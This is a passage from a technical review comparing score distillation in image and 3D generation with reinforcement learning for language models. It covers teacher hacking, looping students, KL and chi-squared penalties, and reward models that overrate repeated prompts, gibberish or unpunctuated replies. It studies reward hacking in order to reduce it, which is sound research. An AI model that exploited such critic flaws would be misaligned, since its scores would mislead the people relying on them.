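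The second kind is tokens that the teacher rates as probable but the student almost never generates. Where the teacher's most probable token was outside the student's top 16, the student gave it a median probability of about 0.0002. In 95.5% of these positions, four samples from the student in the same context would have less than a 1% chance of including that token. TIDE therefore trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, without requiring the student to generate them first. It applies each correction only to the 20% of positions where the corresponding kind of disagreement is largest.

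The tests covered nine mathematics benchmarks, with eight responses per problem, and a program checked the final answers. Average accuracy was 6.87% with standard on-policy distillation and 20.34% with TIDE (20.20% in the paper's introduction). Mean response length fell from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) | Responses without a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
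| None | 6.87% | 13,465 | 57% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.87% | 22,395 | 65% |
| Standard signal, most mismatched 20% of positions only | 14.58% | 29,655 | 52% |
| TIDE, second correction at a quarter of its usual weight | 20.09% | 26,900 | 42% |
| TIDE | 20.34% | 7,294 | 5% |

The two versions of TIDE are almost equally accurate, although one leaves 42% of responses without an answer and the other only 5%. Ending the loops therefore can't be the main source of the higher accuracy. Perhaps the student mostly loops on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

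Standard on-policy distillation didn't lower average accuracy either. Accuracy ended where it had started, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.1% to 25.3%. The responses became longer and more repetitive but no less accurate on average, so this isn't overoptimization in the strict sense.

The large gain also depends on using a pair of models for which standard on-policy distillation produced no improvement. With a second pair, whose predictions were similar from the start, the standard method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%, and TIDE reached 46.7% with responses of about the same length. For the first pair, reinforcement learning on correct answers reached 16.3%, and AOPD, an earlier modification of on-policy distillation, reached 18.3% with even shorter responses than TIDE's.

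### How far a loop resembles a dog with two faces

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the student had to find the domain of log x². It wrote a fluent paragraph about the domain, repeated the paragraph 399 times and never gave an answer. In another, it found the right frequency for a physics problem, then invented and answered 149 further subproblems. The output as a whole is wrong although each sentence plausibly continues the text before it, just as a multi-face object is wrong although each view is a plausible picture of a dog.

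The two cases differ in what the frozen model receives. The image model receives one view at a time, whereas the teacher receives the whole prefix, including every earlier copy of the paragraph, so missing information can't explain why it assigns high probability to another copy. The teacher's task is to predict the next token, and a text that has repeated a paragraph 20 times will probably repeat it again. The prediction is good, but training treats the high probability as a sign that the response is good.

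The remedies therefore differ. MVDream largely removed the extra faces by giving the critic several views at once, but a longer repetitive prefix only made the teacher assign a higher probability to further repetition. Summing the teacher's signal over the whole response wouldn't reliably help either, because the loop in the earlier example had the lower total loss.

### Hacking a teacher with a fixed dataset

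Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about training on a student's own outputs. Their design resembles the gold-evaluator experiments with reward models. A language model with 3 billion parameters, the oracle, stands in for the truth. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million are first trained on a limited set of the oracle's responses, and then the student learns only from the teacher. They measure the student's distance from the teacher, which training is meant to reduce, and its distance from the oracle. They call it teacher hacking when the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle.

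In the main experiment, the teacher wrote summaries of 200,000 news articles in advance, and the student trained on them for 50 passes. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues measured both distances on articles outside the training set, so they distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop approaching the teacher on new articles. When the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every batch, both distances kept falling.

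The variety of the data mattered as well as its freshness. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of summaries constant but used only a fifth of the articles, with five summaries of each. The training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. They found the same effect in an instruction-following task, but not in translation, where the sentences were already short and fairly uniform. When they enlarged the dataset by having the teacher write two or three summaries of every article, the student stayed closer to the oracle.

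Mixing in the student's own responses also worked. When 10% of batches were new responses from the student, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and 50% prevented the hacking completely. One to three passes over the fixed dataset did no harm. Tiapkin and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that requires no oracle. On a log-log plot against training time, the distance from the teacher followed a straight line with fresh data, but with the fixed dataset it left that line when hacking set in.

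The teacher had the same flaws in all of these conditions. The student came closer to both the teacher and the oracle with fresh data than with the fixed dataset. The damage therefore also required many passes over the same responses, since getting close to a flawed teacher wasn't enough to cause it. The effect looks more like an unusual form of overfitting than like the exploitation of particular errors in the teacher.

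### Whether the two papers disagree

Tiapkin and colleagues found that new responses from the student prevent hacking, but Yu and colleagues found that loops became more common in a student trained only on its own new responses. Tiapkin and colleagues also tested a set-up similar to Yu and colleagues', using reverse KL with student-written responses, and the student kept getting closer to the oracle.

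But the two papers don't measure the same thing. In Tiapkin and colleagues' reverse-KL experiment, the distance from the oracle is the sum of the differences between the two models' next-token predictions along the student's own responses. The oracle is also a language model, so if it continues loops as readily as Qwen3-8B did, a looping student would appear close to it. In the forward-KL experiments, the distance is calculated along the oracle's responses, so it doesn't cover any loops in the student's. Yu and colleagues compared final answers with known solutions, which doesn't depend on another language model's predictions. There is no sign that Tiapkin and colleagues' students looped, but their distances could easily have missed it.

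Their outputs were probably too short for the problem to develop in any case. The limit was 128 tokens for the summaries and 80 and 256 for the other two tasks. Yu and colleagues allowed 7,168 tokens in training and 31,744 in testing.

The starting points differed too. Tiapkin and colleagues trained both teacher and student on the same oracle's responses before distillation, which made them more alike. Yu and colleagues' closely matched pair is therefore the better comparison, and the standard method worked well on it. Tiapkin and colleagues also compared the models' complete next-token distributions at every position, so the student could learn about tokens it had never written. Yu and colleagues' standard method used only the token the student wrote, and TIDE's second correction restores some of the missing information about the other tokens.

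Diversity may connect the two results. A student's new responses are useful if they contain new contexts, but a student that loops produces few new contexts. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the share of distinct four-token sequences in a response fell from 0.099 before training to 0.062 after standard on-policy distillation, while TIDE raised it to 0.305. Fresh data can therefore protect a student against memorizing a fixed dataset and still leave it stuck repeating itself.

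### Image models as a reward for simulated bodies

In on-policy distillation the frozen critic is a language model, but a policy can also learn from a diffusion model. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, followed DreamFusion's example and trained simulated people, dogs and robot arms with frozen Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the critic. Their method, TADPoLe, renders a picture after each action, adds noise ε and computes two rewards:

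r_align = ‖ε_y − ε_∅‖²

r_rec = ‖ε_∅ − ε‖² − ‖ε_y − ε‖²

Here ε_y is the noise prediction with the text and ε_∅ is the prediction without it. The first reward is high when the text changes the prediction a lot, and the second is high when the text makes the prediction more accurate. The first measures only the size of the change, so it can be high both for a picture that fits the text and for one that the model would have to change heavily to fit it. Luo and colleagues found that it favours matching pictures only at medium noise levels.

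TADPoLe trained a simulated person to stand almost as well as the true reward did, scoring 254 compared with 288. Walking was harder because a single picture can't show speed and sometimes can't show direction. This limitation resembles the one behind the multi-face problem. Luo and colleagues switched to a video model that evaluated several consecutive frames, and the walking person scored 146, compared with 275 for the true reward. The dog scored only 60, compared with 280. Longer windows didn't always help. With eight frames, the body repeated a coherent movement, but its pose matched the text less well.

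The balance between the two rewards had a large effect on walking. In a test with the simulated person, walking scored 226 when r_align had ten times the weight of r_rec, and 2.7 when the weights were reversed. Standing scored about 250 or more with both weightings. Luo and colleagues warn that the body may also stay still because the picture already matches the noun in the prompt. Results also varied between runs, partly because every reward depends on a random noise draw.

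For the robot arms, Luo and colleagues combined TADPoLe with a simple signal for completing the task. Adding TADPoLe's frozen critic lowered the average success rate over 12 tasks to 42.2%, from 50.6% with the simple signal alone. Success rose from 0% to 40% at opening a door but fell from 93% to 30% at closing a window.

### Motion models and a critic that policies exploited

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, obtained better results with a small diffusion model trained on recordings of human movement. It receives ten consecutive frames of the simulated body's motion, with noise added, and the reward is

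r = exp( −w ‖ε̂ − ε‖² )

where ε̂ is the predicted noise and w sets the scale. The exponential keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so no single motion can earn an extreme score. A second reward usually encourages the task itself, such as reaching a target.

The squared error is the diffusion model's training loss, which DreamFusion had tried and abandoned, although Mu and colleagues describe this as score distillation. Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient through the network, but this doesn't change which motions score best. For the d-dimensional standard Gaussian in the theory section, a perfect model's average error is α_t²σ_t²‖x‖² + α_t⁴d. This is smallest at x = 0, so this reward too can favour the bland average over a typical sample.

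Mu and colleagues found that policies learning a backflip tended to stand still or fall backwards when each reward used one randomly chosen noise level, as in ordinary SDS. Averaging the reward over three fixed noise levels lowered the position error from 0.195 to 0.069 metres. It also made repeated rewards for the same motion nearly identical, so the failures in this case probably came more from noise in the reward than from its optimum.

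Another safeguard divides the error at each noise level by its running average, so that no level dominates. Without this scaling, the average position error over three acrobatic motions rose from 0.057 to 0.176 metres. The policies also start their attempts from poses generated by the diffusion model, which helps them reach natural movements early in training.

Mu and colleagues also compared the diffusion model with another frozen critic. In an older method, adversarial motion priors, a discriminator learns to tell recorded motions from the policy's and keeps learning as the policy improves. The researchers trained a policy and discriminator this way, froze the discriminator, and used it to train a new policy on the same task. The new policy's motions became harder for the discriminator to tell from recordings, but they weren't natural. Over 12 walking styles, a separate classifier recognized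 the intended style in 20.5% of cases, compared with 96.2% both for the discriminator that kept learning and for the frozen diffusion model.

Overoptimization clearly occurred against the frozen discriminator but not the frozen diffusion model, probably because the two were trained differently. The discriminator had learned to separate recordings from the motions of one policy, and a new policy makes different mistakes. The diffusion model had learned from recordings with varying amounts of noise added. Strong noise makes clumsy and natural motions look similar, so the model's predictions remain useful for motions less like the recordings. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the diffusion reward also had the safeguards described above.

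The diffusion model worked less well for skipping. The classifier recognized the style in only 64.6% of cases, compared with 98.5% for policies trained against the discriminator that kept learning. Mu and colleagues also report that policies tend to settle on a few of the possible movements, especially when the motion dataset is large. They suggest that more expressive policies or more detailed instructions to the diffusion model might help.

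## Fixes to the objective, and how they fare in reinforcement learning

Many fixes for score distillation change only how the optimizer uses the critic's output. Most have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. In the table, "built in" means the usual training objective already contains the fix. "In principle only" means the reasoning carries over but experiments don't yet support it.

| Fix in score distillation | Main fault it treats | Counterpart in reinforcement learning | Grade |
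|---|---|---|---|
| Lower guidance weight | Oversaturated colours | Larger KL penalty | Transferred with evidence |
| Model fitted to current renderings (VSD) | Oversmoothing, oversaturation | The policy's own log-probability | Built in |
| Entropy across views | Repeated faces | Variety across replies to one prompt | Transferred with evidence |
| Entropy across views | Repeated faces | Variety within one reply | In principle only |
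| Subtracting a description of flaws | Cartoon-like, oversaturated look | Subtracting the reward for unwanted qualities | Transferred with evidence, for images |
| Different divergence | Low variety | Chi-squared penalty | Transferred with evidence |
| Fewer steps | Extra faces late in refinement | Early stopping | Transferred with evidence |
| Noise schedule | Blur from strong noise | None in ordinary language models | Not transferable |

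### Lower guidance and larger KL penalties

DreamFusion's guidance weight of 100 corresponds to β = 0.01, so lowering it to 6.5 is like raising β to 0.15. In 3D, the lower weight makes colours more natural but loses texture and detail. A larger KL penalty has a similar trade-off, because it keeps outputs closer to the original model's but slows the rise in reward.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did nothing for quality at a given distance from the initial policy. Later tests have been more favourable. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. (The penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to give cautious scores, which is a fix to the critic.)

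*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares image models trained with and without the penalty. The experiments started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used Flow-GRPO for training. One reward measured whether pictures contained the right objects, and the other measured whether text in the pictures was legible. The last three columns are scores that training didn't use.

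| Training | Task score | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (objects), 0.59 (words) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Objects, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Words, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Words, KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

With the penalty, the models did almost exactly as well on the task and much better on everything else. This result and Gao and colleagues' seemingly contradictory one can both be true, because Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same distance from the initial policy, while these runs match in task score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a run with the penalty had moved less far from the initial policy when it reached a given critic score. Past the peak in quality, a run that has moved less far has lost less quality.

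Zhu and colleagues also show uncontrolled drift in their own method, centered reward distillation (CRD), which uses a reference model that follows the policy during training and a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. When the reference followed the policy too quickly, the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the pictures turned into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward for legible words but no longer showed the scene. A larger penalty generally made the pictures look better but slowed training.

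The comparison between guidance and β gets more complicated here, because CRD penalizes distance from the *guided* pretrained model. Its policy generates pictures without guidance, and the unguided pretrained model is too weak to be a good anchor. If we ignore the mismatch between guiding clean and noisy images, the best policy under such a penalty is proportional to

p_ref(x | y) · exp( ω log[ p_ref(x | y) / p_ref(x) ] + r(x)/β )

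Raising β weakens the external reward r but leaves the built-in reward from guidance at full strength. A KL penalty of this kind can therefore preserve the exaggerated colours that guidance causes. Zhu and colleagues found that adding guidance to a competing method, advantage weighted matching (AWM), also made the pictures oversaturated, though it raised the method's ImageReward on the legible-words task from −0.64 to 0.96.

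Guidance can also steer a language model directly. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) trained a small language model to write molecules with requested chemical properties. To favour a new reward without retraining, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without various properties, then shifted the probabilities towards the properties that the reward favours. This raised rewards about as much as many steps of reinforcement learning did, and the molecules stayed varied.

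Raising the guidance strength from 2 to 8 made no difference, unlike in score distillation. One likely reason is that Peysakhovich and Berman allowed only tokens from the most probable 95% of the unguided distribution, so strong guidance couldn't force in an improbable token. Reinforcement learning had no such limit, and for several rewards it produced valid molecules that scored higher than the best combination of properties in the training data but were very unlike that data. Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether this was reward hacking or real optimization.

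*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026, while many other regularizers were used in one generation of models and dropped in the next.

### The policy's own log-probability

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of VSD's second model is the policy's own log-probability, which the KL penalty already contains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual penalty for token t of a reply:

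β ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

The first term makes a token more expensive the more often the policy already produces it. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty separates into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[ log π_ref ]

H is the entropy of the policy. For a single 3D object, the entropy term is constant, so SDS optimizes only the other term.

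Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the reference model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. With the full penalty, the best policy keeps the 60:40 split. With only the log π_ref part, the best policy always answers A, just as SDS climbs to a peak. With no penalty, every split earns the same reward, so random fluctuations in training can push the policy to either answer. If the critic scores B even slightly higher, the best policy without a penalty always answers B.

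Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that maximizing reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning.

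An ordinary language model can compute its own log-probability exactly, so this fix costs almost nothing. A one-step image generator can't, so Luo uses a VSD-style second model to estimate the term ∇ log p_θ in the gradient

−∇r + β ( ∇ log p_θ − ∇ log p_ref )

Using the policy's exact log-probability does no harm in reinforcement learning, because a policy spreads probability over different actions. A single image has no such spread, so a perfectly fitted second model would turn VSD back into SDS.

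### Variety across replies

Having an entropy term doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has a best solution with almost no variety, so that perfect training would still produce a collapsed policy. They start from the familiar optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β), and compare two answers. The normalizing constant cancels, leaving

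π*(A)/π*(B) = [ π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β )

In this example, the reference model gives one correct answer, A, 15 times as often as another, B. The table shows the best policy's preference between them when their rewards are equal and when B's reward is higher by 0.1.

| β | Equal rewards | B's reward higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, 15 to 1 | A, 5.5 to 1 |
| 0.037 | A, 15 to 1 | Even |
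| 0.01 | A, 15 to 1 | B, about 1,500 to 1 |
| 0.001 | A, 15 to 1 | B, about 2 × 10^42 to 1 |

When the two answers earn equal rewards, β doesn't change their relative probabilities, so the rarer answer stays rarer. Equal rewards are common in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. When the rewards differ, the two answers are equally likely only at β = 0.1/ln 15 ≈ 0.037, and at much smaller values the policy almost always gives the same answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting.

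*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability, and says that the KL penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. Both statements are correct, but an answer with a probability of 10^−42 will almost never appear in samples from the policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the original model was more likely to give, but a few apparently settled on "2". The formula only partly explains these results, since it predicts that the original ratio of answers will persist. Random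 drift during training probably contributed.

Their remedy, MARA, changes the reward. It takes the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

In the example with equal rewards and β = 0.01, A keeps its reward of 1 and B's rises to 1.027. The extra 0.027 exactly offsets A's 15-fold advantage. In the test with "1" and "2", the model learned to give both numbers almost equally often in many runs with MARA.

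MARA can be risky with an unreliable critic. Above the threshold, the bonus completely cancels the reference model's influence, so when the critic overrates a nonsensical reply, the bonus is larger the less probable that reply is under the reference model. The KL penalty normally discourages such replies. MARA caused no visible harm when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with a learned reward model and scored the results with a different one.

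| Training | Reward trained on | Separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward model's score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so MARA's lead with the usual reverse KL could be due to chance. Its lead is clearer with forward KL, which measures the divergence in the other direction. Every method reduced another measure of variety, the difference in meaning between answers, below the original model's level.

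*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward r by its probability p. The average of r/p under p is the sum of all rewards, which no policy can change, but the method works if the update treats the divisor as a fixed weight. The update then follows the gradient of Σ r log p, a sum that is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This preserves variety but can leave most of the probability on mediocre outcomes. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the best answer gets only about 1% of the probability.

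For image models, *iADD* (2026) compares a diversity-aware method with a KL penalty more carefully than most papers do, by measuring diversity at equal reward and reward at equal diversity. The penalty made training more resistant to reward hacking, but the diversity-aware method balanced reward and diversity better without it.

These experiments support encouraging variety between replies, which would help with a policy that opens nearly every story with the same line. The fault in 3D is repetition within one output, such as a dog with two faces, and the closest fault in a language model is a reply that loops. TIDE reduced loops without an entropy term, by changing how the student learns from its teacher. The direct counterpart to the 3D fix would be an entropy term across the parts of a reply. A second face on a dog is always an error, but good replies often repeat names, phrases and steps,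 so such a term could penalize them too.

### Subtracting flaws and subtracting averages

For 2D images, McAllister and colleagues improved on SDS by subtracting the critic's prediction for the caption with a list of flaws added. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, do nearly the same with a reward model. They report that the popular reward models each overrate images with a particular defect: HPSv2 overrates reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones.

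Reward models of this type turn the picture into a list of numbers f(x) and the text into another list C, and the reward is proportional to their product. Shen and colleagues score each picture twice, with wanted words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and then with unwanted ones, and train on the difference:

r = f(x) · (C_wanted − C_unwanted)

In semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO), if the model scores red pictures higher regardless of the wording, that bias adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, but a bias that depends on the wording remains.

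They used it to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts. The table shows how often they gave the top rating, "excellent".

| Training | HPSv2.1 | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Same method as SRPO, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
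| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

Training on the ordinary reward raised the HPSv2.1 score but made the pictures less realistic. SRPO did not change the score, yet people liked its pictures far more, so HPSv2.1 alone would not have shown SRPO's benefit.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from cancelling the bias, because SRPO also rewards realism explicitly and the ordinary reward does not. The method also depends on the reward model having learned the words. "Cyberpunk" was rare in the reward model's training data, and training towards it produced grid-like artifacts. Because the prompt appears in both scores, the difference contains little reward for matching it, as in McAllister and colleagues' method. The score on an automatic test of whether pictures contained the right objects fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665.

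Centred rewards look similar but serve a different purpose. CRD generates several pictures for the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Zhu and colleagues need this step because the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus an unknown constant shared by all pictures for that prompt. Subtracting the average removes the constant, so training can match the remaining differences in reward.

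Centring can't remove a critic's bias towards certain pictures. Suppose that a critic adds 0.3 to the score of any glossy picture. A glossy picture that deserves 0.5 gets 0.8, and a plain one that deserves 0.6 gets 0.6. Subtracting the average of 0.7 leaves rewards of +0.1 and −0.1, so training still favours the glossy one. SRPO subtracts one score of a picture from another score of the same picture, so the 0.3 would cancel.

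Zhu and colleagues' comparisons agree with this. They report that AWM and DiffusionNFT also normalize rewards within each group of pictures. On the task of writing legible words, both reached an accuracy of 0.97, but the ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to −0.64 for AWM without guidance and to −0.81 for DiffusionNFT. CRD reached an accuracy of 0.92 with ImageReward still at 0.87. CRD's control of drift is much more likely than its centring to explain why its ImageReward score held up.

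Normalization usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does change the training objective. It has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If all the pictures for a prompt are about equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, a meaningless gap of 0.02 becomes 2. The critic's small errors then count as much as real differences do on other prompts.

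### Chi-squared penalties

Bai and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in score distillation to get more varied results. In reinforcement learning, the best-studied replacement is the chi-squared divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds it to direct preference optimization (DPO) in a method called χPO. DPO uses log z, where z = π/π_ref, as an implicit reward, and χPO replaces log z with z + log z.

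This small change limits how much more probable an output can become. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two limits are about 485 million and 21.

In an example that Huang and colleagues analyze, the reference policy gives a decent reply half the time. The preference data happen not to include two rarer replies, so the critic ranks the worse one higher.

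| Reply | Reference probability | True reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overrated | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Underrated | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| All others | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.30 on average. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the overrated reply 94% of the time and earns 0.03. Under the combined penalty, it gives that reply 26% of the time and earns 0.36. With β raised to 0.5, the KL policy earns 0.33, so good tuning recovers most of the difference in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap grows as the overrated reply becomes rarer.

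They also tested χPO on summarizing online posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often the summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

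The large gaps at β = 0.005 arise partly because χPO adds its penalty on top of the KL term and is therefore stricter at the same β. At their best settings, the two methods perform almost equally well. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same with language models. In several other test environments, they found that results were less sensitive to the strength of the penalty with chi-squared than with KL, and true reward was often higher. The main benefit is that a badly chosen setting does less damage, which is still valuable when nobody can measure true quality during training.

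*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' framework, where the penalty's strength depends on how well the critic agrees with true quality. The strength is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the critic's scores and r is their correlation with true quality on the reference policy's outputs. It is 0.6σ at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.87σ at 0.5. Setting the penalty therefore requires estimating r from a sample of trusted judgements. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the theory of χPO to robust and privacy-preserving training.

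A chi-squared penalty does less to preserve variety among common answers. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.1 higher, β = 0.001 makes the policy choose it practically every time under either penalty. The limit of 1 + R/β doesn't prevent this, because an answer's probability only has to double to go from 0.5 to 1.

### Noise levels and early stopping

Score distillation systems often lower the noise level as optimization proceeds, because strong noise blurs the critic's estimate of the clean picture. Ordinary language models have no noise level to adjust. Image models trained on rewards do, but the advice for them is the opposite.

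Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, using the highest quarter of noise levels, the lowest quarter, or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three results and marked the worst as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacked detail. Training on the lowest quarter produced the most images marked as hacked, probably because denoising at those levels determines texture and colour, where PickScore's bias toward smooth images can do the most harm. This comparison ranks the three versions but doesn't measure how common hacking was overall.

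Strong noise causes less blur in this method because Shen and colleagues add the noise and know exactly what it was. They subtract most of it directly and use the network to remove only the small remainder, so the reward model receives a fairly clear image even at high noise levels. SDS relies on the network's estimate of all the noise.

Taking fewer steps carries over to reinforcement learning more directly. In 3D, Fei and colleagues got single-faced but slightly blurry animals after 300 refinement steps, and extra faces after more. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO peaked after about half a pass over the data and then declined, while χPO kept improving for longer before levelling off. Even χPO got worse by the fourth pass at β = 0.05, so early stopping can still be needed with a stricter penalty.

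A better objective can produce results that early stopping can't. GX-Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout training on the task with "1" and "2". MARA's checkpoints were as correct as those from ordinary training and more varied, so stopping an ordinary run earlier or later wouldn't have produced the same combination of correctness and variety.

Early stopping also requires someone to notice the peak, which is hard to do from the critic's own score because that keeps rising afterward. With DPO at β = 0.005, stopping after one full pass would already have been far too late. Some runs have no useful peak. With Wang's weaker judges, for instance, accuracy fell from the start, so it would have been best not to train against them at all.

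## Fixes to the critic, and how they fare in reinforcement learning

Changing the objective limits how far an optimizer can exploit a critic's errors, but doesn't remove them. Other fixes change the critic, add more critics or use none. The table lists these fixes with the same grades as before and adds a column for the problem that remains after each one.

| Fix in 3D generation | Counterpart in reinforcement learning | Grade | What remains |
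|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that keeps learning | Retrained or adversarially trained reward model | Transferred with evidence | Errors the new training data don't cover |
| Several views at once | Several turns of a conversation at once | In principle only | Overoptimization |
| Several views at once | Many replies reviewed together | Transferred with evidence | Patterns that haven't appeared yet |
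| Correction for front views | Correction for length or style | Transferred with evidence | New exploits |
| Several critics | Reward-model ensemble | Transferred with evidence | Errors the members share |
| Separate evaluator | Separate evaluator | Transferred with evidence | Errors it shares with the critic |
| Training on real objects | Supervised training on good replies | Built in | The limits of the examples |
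| Training on real objects | Improving on the best examples | Not transferable | The need for a critic |

### Letting the critic learn from the optimizer's outputs

VSD also trains a network on the optimizer's outputs, but that network only models the current renderings. If the frozen diffusion model assigns a high probability to a second face, fitting another model to pictures of the two-faced dog doesn't change that probability. The adversarial method of Wei and colleagues trains its discriminator more fully than VSD does, but still builds half of it from the frozen model.

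In reinforcement learning, engineers can retrain the reward model, but they need labels to identify new, high-scoring outputs that are actually bad. The trials differ mainly in where those labels come from.

The most direct approach is to collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. A gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 pairs of replies per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best, though some overoptimization remained and most methods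 gained little after the third round.

By the fourth round, pooling has also quadrupled the training data, which reduces overoptimization by itself. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs did much better than the first one, which was trained on just as many. So it must also matter that the labels cover what the policy now produces.

In these comparisons, every round started from the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better critic therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

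Each repair to the critic may just move the problem elsewhere. Wahi distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, where the policy develops new exploits in response to every repair. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the critic's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, so the benefits of the repairs did accumulate. However, the models were small, and human labels would be noisier than a fixed gold evaluator's.

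Engineers can also search for the critic's errors before training the policy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an adversarial policy to write replies that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second one, R₂, scores poorly. Its reward is

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ stays above its average for ordinary replies. Their method, Adv-RM, found distinct weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to replies without punctuation.

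They added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process once. This needs no new human labels because it assumes a reply is bad when the two models disagree strongly enough. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

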